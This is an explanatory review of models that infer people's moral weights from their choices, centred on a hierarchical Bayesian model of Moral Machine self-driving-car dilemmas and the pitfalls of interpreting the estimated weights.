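A defender of the model can reply that weights depend on context. Delton and colleagues already define the ratio as applying to a particular person at a particular moment, and they expect it to vary with what is at stake and who is watching. Quillien and colleagues accept that people construct utility functions on the spot in different contexts, and that others may not expect someone who is generous in public to be generous in private.

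This reply can account for both the chaperone and the professor, but it makes the model less predictive. If every situation can have its own weights, a modeller can explain any choice after the fact by saying that the weights were different in that situation. Even after observing a mother at home for a year, the modeller would have no basis for predicting what she would do on the school trip. With a single set of weights, the modeller could use her behaviour at home to make a definite prediction about the trip, though it might be wrong.

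The model can regain some testable content if we specify in advance which situations share weights. For instance, we could propose that kinship counts the same way for professors, chaperones and hiring managers when they are on duty, and then use the behaviour of some to predict that of the others. McManus and colleagues found a hint of such regularity in an exploratory analysis. In everyday settings, participants who valued family and reciprocity more showed a stronger preference for helpers who chose relatives, but these values made no difference when the helpers were in impartial roles. We would expect this pattern if the role set one particular weight to zero for most people.

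### How weights change over time

Context has to change a chaperone's weights within an afternoon and back by evening. Weights can also change more slowly. According to Qi's *Understanding the representation and dynamics of welfare tradeoff ratios*, people infer how much others value them and adjust their own ratios in return. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose two mechanisms for even slower changes, in which people revise their moral principles as they grow up or form new attachments.

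In external alignment, a learner adopts the weights of people she values. She chooses her own weights w(p) to maximise

−Σ a(L,i) × Σ (w(p) − w_i(p))²

where a(L,i) is how much she, the learner L, currently values person i, and w_i(p) is the weight that she thinks i puts on principle p. The outer sum runs over people and the inner one over principles. The result is an average of their weights in which the people she values more count for more. If she values her mother at 1 and a neighbour at 0.25, and their kin weights are 0.5 and 0.1, her own becomes (0.5 + 0.025)/1.25 = 0.42. Her new weights may then lead her to value other people, whose weights enter the average in turn.

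An average always lies between the highest and lowest values that go into it, so external alignment can spread an existing outlook but cannot create a more impartial one than anybody already has. In internal alignment, the learner revises her weights to fit her feelings about particular people. She chooses weights to maximise

−Σ (a(L,i) − Σ w(p) × f(p,L,i))²

where a(L,i) includes her personal feelings about i, and f(p,L,i) marks, as before, whether principle p applies to their relationship. The expression in brackets is the gap between how much she values someone and how much her principles say she should.

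The woman who fell in love with a foreign stranger has such a gap. She values him at 0.45, but her principles alone give him only 0.05. If he and her sister were the only other people she knew, she could close the gap exactly by moving her kin weight of 0.3 and her in-group weight of 0.1 to all people, raising that weight from 0.05 to 0.45. Both of them would then get 0.45 from her principles, but so would every other stranger. In practice, she also knows strangers she has no feelings about, and they pull her weights the other way, so a single attachment in a large society may change her weights only a little.

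Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues contrast loving a saint with loving a sinner. Someone who admires Martin Luther King can copy his impartial principles. Huck Finn becomes fond of Jim, a runaway slave, but has no moral leader to copy, so he has to revise his own principles to make sense of the friendship. People can also respond to a conflict between attachment and principle in other ways. A homophobic father who learns that his son is gay might come to care more about people in general, but he might also make an exception for his son, love him less, or live with the inconsistency.

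A simulation of successive generations, each with 20 agents in two equal groups, tested how these mechanisms could affect a whole society. The agents started with high weights on kin and in-group. In each generation, 5%, 15% or 25% of them formed an attachment to someone other than their caregiver. When the simulation assigned these attachments at random, about half were to members of the other group. At 5%, or one agent per generation, there was little lasting change. At 15%, weight shifted completely to all people and indirect reciprocity, but only after many generations. At 25%, these broader principles were dominant after three generations.

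Change was much slower when agents formed attachments mainly to those they interacted with most, who were usually in their own group. Even at 25%, the broader principles took around ten generations to overtake the narrower ones. With internal alignment turned off, there was little or no change at any of the three rates.

The authors chose the rates of attachment rather than fitting them to historical data, so the simulation shows what the model implies, not what happened in any society. In another simulation, a society that began with impartial principles kept them even when most new attachments were within groups, because those principles already covered everyone. The authors call this a "moral ratchet effect", but every new attachment in that simulation was positive. When they made a single impartial learner hate someone in her own group, her weights narrowed to kin and direct reciprocity.

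## How can a person's weights be inferred from a few choices?

A learner who wants to adopt the weights of people she admires can see only what they do, so she must infer their weights from their choices. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues treat this as an inverse problem. The utility function maps weights to choices, and the learner works backwards from a few choices to the weights that probably produced them. Kim and colleagues tried to infer weights this way from real people's answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars.

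### The Moral Machine

The answers came from the Moral Machine, a website that had collected more than 30 million answers from over three million people by October 2017. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and the respondent decides whether the car should stay on course or swerve, with somebody dying in either case. A typical session has 13 dilemmas.

The website picks the potential victims from twenty characters who vary in gender, age, fitness, social status and species. Victims can be passengers or pedestrians, and pedestrians can be crossing on a green light or a red one. In one dilemma, staying on course kills three elderly people who are crossing on red, while swerving kills the car's three passengers, a child and two adults.

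Anyone who stays on course here might be favouring the child, blaming the pedestrians for ignoring the light, or declining to intervene. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out that people resolve such ambiguities effortlessly in everyday life. If a student picks Brown University over Penn State, we assume that she likes small classes, not that she prefers names near the start of the alphabet. A statistical model can't favour the more plausible explanation in this way unless the modeller builds in assumptions about which motives are likely.

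### From characters to utilities

Kim and colleagues describe each outcome with a list of 24 numbers. Twenty count the survivors of each character type, and the other four record circumstances, such as how many survivors were crossing on red. If the car swerves in the dilemma above, the list has a 2 for elderly men, a 1 for elderly women and a 3 for crossing on red.

A matrix A of zeros and ones, with 18 rows and 24 columns, then converts this list of characters, Θ, into a list of abstract features, AΘ. Abstract features are general properties that different characters share. A female doctor, for example, adds one to the counts for female, doctor and human. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) lists all 18 features: male, female, young, old, infancy, pregnancy, large, fit, executive, doctor, homeless, criminal, human, non-human, passenger, legal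 crossing, illegal crossing and intervention by the car.

The utility of an outcome is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the respondent's weight on that feature:

u(Θ) = w₁(AΘ)₁ + w₂(AΘ)₂ + … + w₁₈(AΘ)₁₈

The table applies some invented weights to the dilemma above. It leaves out gender, to which this respondent gives no weight.

| Feature | Weight | Count if the car swerves | Count if it stays on course |
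|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.0 | 3 | 3 |
| Old | −0.3 | 3 | 0 |
| Young | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Illegal crossing | −0.4 | 3 | 0 |
| Passenger | −0.1 | 0 | 3 |
| Intervention | −0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Utility** | | **0.7** | **3.2** |

Swerving is 2.5 units worse than staying on course, so the logistic formula gives a probability of about 8% that the respondent makes the car swerve.

Like the principles in the simulated society, the features carry over to new cases. A respondent's answers about male doctors help predict how she treats female doctors, because the weight on being a doctor applies to both.

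But the features describe only the victims, whereas kinship and reciprocity, in the theory of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, are ties to the person who chooses. None of the pedestrians is the respondent's sister, and none of them has ever lent her money. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) accordingly describes the results as utilities that respondents attach to characteristics of possible accident victims. The study therefore tests the form of the theory, in which people weigh abstract considerations and resemble others in their group. It does not test kinship or reciprocity. (The weights also differ in kind, since they can be negative and don't have to add up to one.)

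### Borrowing from the group

Thirteen answers are not many for estimating 18 weights. Suppose we have eight answers from one respondent. If each dilemma contrasts the features in a new way, some set of 18 weights will reproduce all eight answers, even if she chose by tossing a coin. Many other sets will too, and they can predict different answers to the ninth dilemma. Looking for the best fit does not help, because multiplying all the weights in any of these sets by ten always makes the eight answers more probable under the model.

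Hierarchical Bayesian inference gets around this by using other people's answers as well. Any Bayesian method starts with a prior, which says how probable each set of weights is before we see the respondent's answers. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability that a person with those weights would have given these answers. The product, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, is the posterior. In a hierarchical model, the prior comes from the respondent's group:

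wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Here wᵢ stands for the weights of respondent i, and w_g is the group norm, the average weights in the group. In the formula, members' weights are spread around the norm in a bell curve. The covariance matrix, Σ_g, describes how widely the weights on each feature vary and which weights tend to rise and fall together.

We can see the effect with a single weight, w, which says how much more a child counts than an adult. Let the group norm be 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Every dilemma pits one child against one adult, so the probability of saving the child is 1/(1 + exp(−w)). A new respondent saves the adult twice. From her answers alone, the best estimate of w would be minus infinity, since she has never saved a child. With the group as the prior, her most probable weight is the one that maximises

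−(w − 1)²/2 − 2 log(1 + exp(w))

The first term penalises distance from the group norm, and the second penalises weights that make her two answers improbable. The maximum is at exactly w = 0.

| Answers so far | Most probable weight | Probability that she saves the next child |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 73% |
| Saved the adult twice | 0.00 | 50% |
| Saved the adult eight times | −1.06 | 26% |

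Before she answers anything, the best guess is that her weights match the group average. Two answers move the estimate part of the way towards the weights her choices suggest, and eight move it much further. The estimate moves less when the group's members are more alike. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same two answers would lower the estimate of her weight only to 0.67, and we would still expect her to save the next child 66% of the time.

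Because of the covariance, this information also changes the respondent's estimated weights on features she has not yet encountered. Kim and colleagues expect a culture that values infants highly to value pregnant women highly too. Suppose the weights on children and on pregnancy have a correlation of 0.6 in the group, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the norm for pregnancy is 1.2. When the respondent's estimated weight on children falls from 1 to 0, her estimated weight on pregnancy falls from 1.2 to 0.6, although no pregnant woman has appeared in her dilemmas. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues allowed for such correlations in principle, such as between concern for kin and concern for the in-group, but set them to zero in their simulations.

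So far the example has taken the group norm as known. In practice, the model estimates the norm, the covariance and everyone's weights together:

P(w, w_g, Σ_g | answers) ∝ P(answers | w) × P(w | w_g, Σ_g) × P(w_g) × P(Σ_g)

where w without a subscript stands for the weights of all the respondents, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The last two terms are priors for the group itself. Kim and colleagues centre the norm on zero, so the model starts out assuming that the average respondent is indifferent to every feature. Each person's answers then help to estimate the norm, and the norm helps to estimate each person's weights. As an illustration, they fitted the model to 1,287 answers from 99 randomly chosen Danes. This gave a Danish norm, a covariance matrix and a set of weights for each person, and the three respondents whose weights they show differ visibly from one another.

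A child learning morality from the adults around her has a harder task, because she also has to work out who is friends with whom. A woman who helps her neighbour may put a high weight on direct reciprocity, or she may care about her group in general and have no special tie to him. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a learner that infers the ties and the weights together and starts by assuming that friendships are rare. Its estimates became more accurate as the number of observed decisions rose from 500 to 1,000 to 2,000. It soon identified the members of the wider cooperative community, but it was slower to identify particular friendships and made more mistakes about them. Most of the decisions it saw were by its own relatives and group, and it remained quite uncertain about the weights of outsiders.

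There is some evidence that people make inferences of this general kind. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants predicted the choices of artificial agents whose preferences the researchers had fixed in advance. A Bayesian model with a continuous range of possible preferences matched the participants' predictions better than did non-Bayesian models or a model that sorts agents into a few types.

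### Predicting the remaining answers

To test the model, Kim and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 Moral Machine users who had completed at least one session and kept each person's first 13 answers. They then drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 of these people. They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers, at most 1,024 answers per sample, and used it to predict the other five.

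They compared the hierarchical model with three simpler ones.

| Model | What has a weight | Does each person have her own weights? | Do people's answers inform each other's weights through a group norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared character weights | 24 characters and circumstances | No | No |
| Shared feature weights | 18 abstract features | No | No |
| Separate individuals | 18 abstract features | Yes | No |
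| Hierarchical | 18 abstract features | Yes | Yes |

Two of the models give everyone the same weights and differ only in whether those weights belong to characters or to features, so the difference in their accuracy shows the benefit of abstraction. Comparing the hierarchical model with the one that gives everyone the same feature weights shows the benefit of letting people differ. Comparing the hierarchical model with the one that fits each person separately shows the benefit of using information about the group.

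The hierarchical model's accuracy rose consistently as the number of respondents grew. The two models with shared weights also improved, but the separate-individuals model did not, because it estimates each person's weights without using other people's answers. Kim and colleagues interpret the gaps between the accuracy curves as gains from abstraction, from individual weights and from the group, but they give no percentages in their discussion.

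That is reasonable evidence that we can learn more from a few answers when we combine them with other people's, but weaker evidence for other parts of the model. No comparison isolates the effect of the covariance, because only the hierarchical model includes it. All four models also add up weighted counts and turn the difference into a probability with the same logistic formula, so the test cannot show that people's choices have this additive form. Including a rival such as "save the larger group, and otherwise stay on course" would have been useful.

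Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, applied the method to a German laboratory study in which participants drove a car in virtual reality and had to choose which lane to hit. With six features, the hierarchical model predicted 82% of the choices not used to fit it. It did better than a version with one set of weights for everybody and a version that weighted all the features equally. The method therefore works outside the website, where Sivill doubted that everyone took the questions seriously because the format was like a game.

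### Are these the right features?

The matrix determines which influences the model can identify. If respondents care about something that the 18 features leave out, such as how many years of life each victim has left, its influence will appear in the weights of the features that correlate with it, in this case young and old. A feature can also be present in the wrong form. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) found that people may treat a child who crosses illegally differently from what separate weights on age and legality would predict.

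Choosing the features is fairly easy on a website where the designers create every dilemma from a fixed cast of characters. Sivill also tried the method on 20 more varied dilemmas, with subjects ranging from coma patients to bear attacks, and found the features much harder to choose. Accuracy improved as the number of features rose to seven, then fell as more were added. With eleven, the fitting procedure failed to settle on an answer. Sivill did not conclude that seven features are enough to describe morality. The limit probably has more to do with how rarely each feature appears in such a varied set of cases.

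Wojtowicz and colleagues used a language model to choose the features. They gave it pairs of actions from everyday dilemmas, asked it for reasons to choose each action, and had it condense the reasons into ten dimensions, including moral integrity, social harmony, privacy and respect for tradition. They then estimated each person's weights on these dimensions from 20 choices. Among the 153 participants who only made choices, the ten named dimensions predicted left-out choices 8.1 percentage points better than ten random dimensions drawn from the same numerical representation of the text. The method uses no group norm and can work with few answers because it limits the number of considerations that could explain a choice.

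Other participants in the study could correct the computer's inferences. After each choice, they saw statements of what the choice implied about their preferences and could confirm or remove each statement, which added another 4.5 points of accuracy. Letting them adjust the strength of each preference added 2.3 points. The corrections helped less as participants made more choices.

Sivill had similar success with people's stated views. The German drivers had rated, from one to seven, how far they agreed with general statements, such as that protecting oneself should take priority over protecting others. When Sivill centred each driver's prior halfway between the group norm and these views, accuracy rose to 85.5%, although it varied a good deal with how the data were split. It may therefore be worth asking people a few direct questions, even if they don't always act on their answers.

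The German study's model also had a feature for self-preservation, one of the six principles from the original theory, because the drivers could sacrifice themselves. *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences* (Zoh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the hierarchical method to estimate weights on two moral principles: protecting whoever would suffer most and minimising total suffering. In the experiment, 68 people in South Korea chose whether one person or a group of three or four should undergo a painful cold test, and for how long.

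If the choice is between 60 seconds for one person and 30 seconds for each of three people, the principle of protecting the worst-off favours giving the pain to the group, because the longest ordeal is then 30 seconds shorter. Minimising the total favours giving it to the one person, because it saves 30 seconds overall. In a simplified version of the model, a participant with a weight of α on the first principle and 1 − α on the second prefers to give the pain to the group whenever α is above one half. The group-level estimate of α was 0.95. (The full model also has a threshold for how much harm to one person is acceptable.)

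Each participant made 150 choices, and the model estimated only three numbers per person. When Zoh and colleagues tested whether their method could recover known values of α, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.98. Estimates of individual weights depend much less on the group here than they would after eight answers to the Moral Machine.

### Who belongs to the group?

Kim and colleagues say that a group can be a country, a culture or a region with shared customs, but in the prediction test they treated each random sample of users as one group, wherever its members lived. The improvement with larger samples therefore shows that Moral Machine users in general have enough in common for some users' choices to help predict those of others. Whether a Danish norm, for example, would predict Danes' choices better than a worldwide norm remains untested by this result.

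The bell curve is a further assumption, which implies that most members are close to the norm and very few are far from it. Sivill questioned whether morality is like that, and tried priors that let people differ more from the norm or that make extreme weights more likely. Allowing more variation significantly improved accuracy in the German data, as did allowing stronger correlations between weights than Kim and colleagues had.

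Wiedeman and colleagues examined the same assumption with simulated respondents, whose true weights they knew. The weights followed a bell curve in some populations and were skewed to various degrees in others. Even in the skewed populations, a hierarchical model that wrongly assumed a bell curve predicted choices better than a model that used only each individual's eight answers. When the weights were skewed, a neural network trained on 2,000 respondents did better still, although it ignored individual differences. Because the simulated respondents all followed the additive model, the results show how the methods behave but not how skewed real people's weights are.

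A group with two camps is a worse problem. Suppose 80% of its members give children an extra weight of 1, and 20% give them an extra weight of −1. The norm is then 0.6, which is nobody's actual weight, and the standard deviation is 0.8. If a member of the minority saves the adult in her first two dilemmas, the hierarchical model estimates her weight at about zero. A learner who knew about the two camps would already think it about 65% likely that she was in the minority, with a weight of −1.

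How much this matters depends on the purpose. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) aimed to settle new dilemmas by something like a vote. It learned the preferences of 1,303,778 Moral Machine users from 18,254,285 comparisons, about 14 each, and then summarised them all in a single model. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) analyses how often a minority gets its way in disputed cases under this procedure. Under the hierarchical method, members of a minority at least keep their own weights, which move away from the norm as each person answers more questions.

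### What does a forced choice reveal?

Every Moral Machine dilemma requires an answer, and the model treats each answer as evidence of what the respondent prefers. It allows for error only through the logistic formula, which makes mistakes rarer as the difference in utility grows. Real mistakes don't always follow this pattern. One respondent might find the choice between a child and an adult difficult and save the child nine times in ten, while another is certain that the child should live but clicks the wrong button one time in ten. The model would give both of them a weight of about 2.2 on children. For a choice between two children and two adults, it would predict that both save the children almost 99% of the time, but the careless respondent would still do so only 90% of the time.

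A modeller can estimate such habits along with the preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models that play repeated games. Its choice rule has separate parameters for how precisely a player follows its utilities, how much it tends to repeat its last move, how far ahead it plans and how often it lapses. But eight answers per person would provide very little information about these extra parameters.

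Some moral views apply only to a set of decisions taken together. Suppose a respondent wants self-driving cars to spare men and women equally often across all accidents. Her view doesn't determine whether to save the man or the woman in a single dilemma, so she might pick at random. Someone who considers gender irrelevant might do the same, and the weights inferred for male and female would be equal for both respondents. But if a manufacturer programmed its cars to save the woman whenever everything else was equal, only the first respondent would have to object. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, show that separate comparisons cannot reveal the strongest views of this kind, even to a learner who suspects that people hold them. They also argue that forcing respondents to choose can hide their indecision.

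When answers are scarce, the modeller can try to ask more informative questions. In active learning, a computer chooses each new dilemma based on the respondent's previous answers, usually to reduce the greatest remaining uncertainty about her weights. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared this approach with random questions in simulations. A Bayesian version learned faster than random questioning when respondents erred more often in close cases, as the logistic formula assumes. When the simulated respondents changed their values drastically partway through and the cases had many features, it did no better than random questioning, and sometimes worse, because it had chosen its questions using answers that no longer reflected their values.

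Active learning also failed to help much when the respondents' way of deciding was very different from the model's. If a respondent follows a short series of yes-or-no tests and the computer fits a weighted sum, it can only find the weighted sum that best imitates her, even with well-chosen questions. A quick answer suggests that one option seemed much better than the other, so response times might provide more information without extra questions, as Kim proposed in *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles*.

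## What does reading the weights tell an observer?

Any method of estimating a respondent's weights gives an observer a short list of labelled numbers, such as 1.2 for a child and 0.6 for a doctor. Kim and colleagues think one of the model's main advantages is that people can read such a list. Readers can learn a lot from it, but some of the most tempting conclusions don't follow.

### Why Kim and colleagues wanted readable weights

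Kim and colleagues wanted to design machines that could learn people's moral values and act on them, as a self-driving car might have to. People can give reasons for their moral decisions, and Kim and colleagues wanted the machines to have similarly "explicable processes". They objected that deep learning, the obvious alternative, usually needs millions of labelled examples to train a neural network. They also noted that critics call it a black box, because nobody can tell from the network's many adjustable numbers why it gave a particular answer.

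They also had the law in mind, because they expected European legislation due in 2018 to ban automated decisions that had an adverse legal effect on someone, which put many commercial uses of deep learning in doubt. The General Data Protection Regulation is less strict, since it allows such decisions in some cases, such as when the person gives explicit consent. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Computational ethics*, add a practical reason. Machines do little good if people won't use them, and people are less likely to trust a machine whose ethics comes from a black box.

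### What a reader can do with the list

The case for readable weights consists of five separate claims.

- Each weight has a stated meaning. A weight of 0.6 on "doctor" is the amount by which an outcome's utility rises if one of the survivors is a doctor and everything else stays the same.
- The ratio of two weights gives an exchange rate.
- A reader can break a single decision down into contributions from each feature.
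- She can compare the weights of different people or groups.
- If she finds a weight objectionable, she can change it and work out what the new model would do.

The exchange rate between two weights compares features, not whole people. Suppose being a child has a weight of 1.2, being a doctor 0.6, and being human 1. The rate between child and doctor is two to one, so replacing one ordinary adult with a child raises the utility by 1.2, as much as replacing two ordinary adults with two doctors. But saving two doctors adds 3.2 to the utility and saving one child adds only 2.2, because the weight for being human is counted once for each person saved.

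To see how a decision breaks down, take the earlier dilemma in which the car could kill three elderly people crossing on red or swerve and kill its three passengers. Staying on course came out 2.5 units ahead, and that lead has these parts:

| Feature | Contribution in favour of staying on course |
|---|---|
| Illegal crossing | 1.2 |
| Old | 0.9 |
| Young | 0.5 |
| Intervention | 0.2 |
| Human | 0 |
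| Passenger | −0.3 |
| **Total** | **2.5** |

The red light contributes most because it applies to three people, even though the respondent's weight on illegal crossing (−0.4) is smaller in size than her weight on being young (0.5). If the light had been green, the difference would have fallen to 1.3, because crossing legally has no weight, and the probability that she makes the car swerve would have risen from 8% to 21%. She would still probably have stayed on course, so the red light was not decisive.

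### Stronger values or steadier choices?

Suppose a respondent has to choose between saving one child and one doctor who are otherwise alike. If her weights are 1.2 for the child and 0.6 for the doctor, the difference in utility is 0.6, and the logistic formula gives a probability of about 65% that she saves the child. A second respondent with weights of 2.4 and 1.2 has the same two-to-one exchange rate, but she saves the child about 77% of the time.

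The second respondent might care twice as much about both, or she might care exactly as much as the first and choose more consistently. Choices alone cannot separate the size of the weights from b, the consistency of choice. With the first respondent's weights and a b of 2 instead of 1, the probability is again 77%.

Hess and Rose apply this to studies of many people in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* (2012). If respondents differed only in how consistently they chose, all their estimated weights would rise and fall in exact proportion. In practice, people probably differ in both consistency and values. Some researchers tried to separate the two by adding a random term for consistency to their models, and took the better fit as a sign of success. Hess and Rose argue that those models fit better only because they allow more flexible distributions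 of weights.

Kim and colleagues take a correlation between the weights on infancy and pregnancy in their model's covariance matrix as a sign that people regard the two as related. But if most respondents favour both infants and pregnant women, those who answer more carefully will have larger weights on both, so the weights will be correlated even if nobody connects the two ideas.

Hess and Rose think additional measurements of the same people could help separate the two. Response times are one candidate, since Kim and colleagues found that people answered more slowly when the model gave the options similar utilities. Someone who is inconsistent because she finds the options nearly equal is likely to be slow, while someone clicking carelessly may be quick.

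Comparisons between groups raise the same problem. The sociologist Paul Allison warned in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (1999) that they can mislead if the model leaves more variation unexplained in one group than in the other. Mood points out in *Logistic Regression* (2010) that omitting an influence changes the estimated weights even when that influence is unrelated to the features in the model.

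Suppose people in two countries all give a child an extra weight of 1.2 over an adult. People in the second country also care about how the victims are dressed, which the researchers did not record. The clothes add 2 to the child's side in half the dilemmas and subtract 2 in the other half. People in the first country then save the child 77% of the time, and people in the second about 64%. From these percentages, the model would estimate the second country's weight on children at 0.56, less than half the true value. It would also estimate a true weight of 0.6 on doctors at 0.26, so the exchange rate between children and doctors would remain close to two to one.

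*On group comparisons with logistic regression models* argues that such worries are usually misplaced. One version of them matters only if researchers are interested in an unobserved quantity behind the answers. A reader who wants to know how often each country saves children can rely on the 77% and the 64%. But utility is an unobserved quantity, so this worry is justified for a reader who treats the weights as a measure of how much people care.

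Exchange rates largely avoid this problem, but they can be very imprecise when the weight being divided by is uncertain. If the weight on doctors could be anywhere between 0.1 and 1.1, a child's weight of 1.2 is between about one and twelve times as large. That much uncertainty is plausible with only eight answers from each respondent.

### Which feature gets the credit?

Suppose a hospital wants to learn its staff's priorities from their past decisions about which patient to treat first. The records show that the staff favoured doctors, but every doctor among the patients also worked at the hospital, and no other patient did. If these patients have a total extra weight of 0.6, the model could assign it all to being a doctor, all to being a colleague, or half to each. All three versions fit the records equally well, but they predict that the staff would choose a doctor from another hospital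 over an otherwise identical patient who is not a doctor 65%, 50% or 57% of the time, respectively.

*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) discusses the same problem. If two inputs are identical, a method that penalises redundancy will arbitrarily use one and ignore the other. A bell-curve prior centred on zero, with the same spread for each weight, would split the weight evenly between them, because it makes two weights of 0.3 more probable than weights of 0.6 and 0. Both solutions fit the patients' records equally well.

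This can happen even when the features don't match perfectly. Zhang and colleagues generated artificial data from known formulas and trained two additive models, each with three inputs. One used the inputs that directly affected the outcome. The other replaced one of those inputs with one of its causes. Their average errors were 0.528 and 0.539, a difference no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving experts several good models to compare, since any single model may look more certain than it is.

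An experimenter can do better by inventing cases that have one feature without the other, such as a doctor who works elsewhere. The Moral Machine does this for many pairs of features, but not all. Its twenty characters include no elderly doctors, so a prediction about one assumes that the weights on "old" and "doctor" can simply be added.

Weights also depend on how the modeller codes the features. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, uses the example of travel time. If we measure it in hours instead of minutes, its weight becomes sixty times larger, but the model makes the same predictions. Likewise, if a patient's expected gain in life has a weight of 0.03 per year, it has a weight of 0.3 per decade. If each dependent has a weight of 0.2, dependents look much more important than life gained when we count in years, but less important when we count in decades.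 We can only say which matters more after choosing amounts to compare, such as five extra years and one extra dependent.

The weights also depend on the choice of baseline, even for features that are simply present or absent. In the example, a child's 1.2 is an advantage over an ordinary adult. If elderly people have a weight of −0.3 on the same scale, making them the baseline changes the weights to 1.5 for children and 0.3 for ordinary adults. A doctor's advantage over someone else of the same age is still 0.6, so the ratio of the "child" weight to the "doctor" weight rises from 2 to 2.5. Both ratios are correct, because the first uses a child's advantage over an adult and the second uses a child's advantage over an elderly person.

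Similarly, if everyone in a set of dilemmas is either male or female, adding 0.5 to both of those weights and subtracting 0.5 from the weight on being human leaves every prediction unchanged. A reader who doesn't know how the modeller fixed these numbers can compare the weights on "male" and "female" with each other but can't interpret their absolute sizes.

### Why favour doctors at all?

Kim and colleagues suggest that a respondent who saves a female doctor instead of an ordinary man values doctors as rare members of society who contribute to its welfare. They may be right, but a weight of 0.6 doesn't support this explanation over others. The respondent might expect the doctor to treat the other crash victims, believe that people who have spent years caring for others deserve something in return, or have a mother who is a doctor.

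These motives lead to different choices in new cases. If she is thinking of future patients, she should give less weight to a doctor who has just retired. If she wants to reward past service, retirement should make no difference, but a newly qualified doctor should count for less. If she hopes for help at the scene, she should favour a nurse too, and lose interest in doctors if no one else is hurt. The single weight averages over all these possibilities. An experimenter could divide "doctor" into narrower features and estimate a weight for each, but the same question would arise again for those. (Asking respondents for their reasons is another option, although people's explanations of their own choices are not always accurate.)

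### Readable models and faithful ones

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that institutions should use models people can read, rather than black boxes with a second model to explain them. The second model can't match the black box exactly, or the black box would be unnecessary. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten. Even when they agree, they may use different information.

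Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. The news organisation ProPublica built a readable linear model of the tool's scores. Race influenced that model's output, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, and Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race beyond those correlations. ProPublica's model may have approximated the scores quite well while relying on different factors from those COMPAS used.

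A list of moral weights can be the procedure that makes a decision or an outside model of that procedure. If a car calculates with the weights, they faithfully describe how it decides. If we estimate the weights from a woman's answers, we have only a model of her, as ProPublica had only a model of COMPAS. Our model is readable because people can follow its calculation, but it is faithful to her only if that calculation corresponds to her reasons. She may have reasoned differently, even if she finds the model a sensible account of her choices.

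Better predictions don't guarantee faithfulness either, because many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. Even readable models of the same kind can differ in this way. According to *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), some additive models predict well using a few features with complicated effects, and others using more features with simpler effects. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that two such models can also explain the same prediction differently.

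In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) tested readable models on simulated decision-makers whose procedure they knew. One chose between two kidney patients by counting points. A patient got one point each for gaining more years of life than the other patient, having any dependents, and having waited more than six years. The researchers added random noise to the difference in points. An ordinary weighted sum predicted 74% of the choices held back for testing, and their model, which can learn such cut-offs, predicted 76%. The difference in accuracy is small, but a reader of the weighted sum would wrongly think that a third dependent counted as much as the first.

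In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin replies that a readable model can be useful without describing what causes an outcome. For example, past crimes help predict future crimes without causing them. She recommends using one method to make predictions and others to find out what produced the data. That is sensible for a court or a power company. But Kim and colleagues claimed that their model describes well how the human mind processes moral dilemmas, and readable weights do not support that claim any more than accurate predictions do.

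An observer can use a model's weights to see why a prediction was wrong. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) fitted an additive model to about 12 million Moral Machine choices between two groups of pedestrians. When a car was heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally and could swerve into a cat crossing legally, the model predicted that 41% of people would save the woman, but 78% did. The weights showed that large penalties for crossing illegally and for making the car swerve had outweighed the woman's advantage over the cat. Agrawal and colleagues could then add a term for choices between humans and animals.

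### Additive models, decision trees and neural networks

A decision tree is a series of questions, such as "Does either patient have dependents?", in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of simple calculations whose results combine in complicated ways. The table shows what someone affected by a decision could do with each model. It also shows how accurately each model predicted people's choices between kidney patients in two studies, with 15 and 40 participants, as Cousins and colleagues reported.

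| Model | What a user can check | What a user can contest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | Each feature's contribution to the result | A weight, or the absence of a feature | 90% and 89% |
| Decision tree | The path from the answers to the decision | A question, a cut-off or a branch | 83% and 79% |
| Neural network | How the result changes when an input changes | A pattern of results | 89% and 86% |

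*Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025) rates decision trees as more interpretable than weighted sums because a reader can follow a rule from start to finish. For one participant in the first kidney study, a weighted sum predicted 76% of choices and a tree predicted 70%. The weights showed that dependents and alcohol mattered most to this person and past crimes hardly at all. The tree did not show how little past crimes mattered, but it did show two patterns that the weights could not represent: having any dependents mattered much more than how many, and years of life gained counted only for patients with no dependents.

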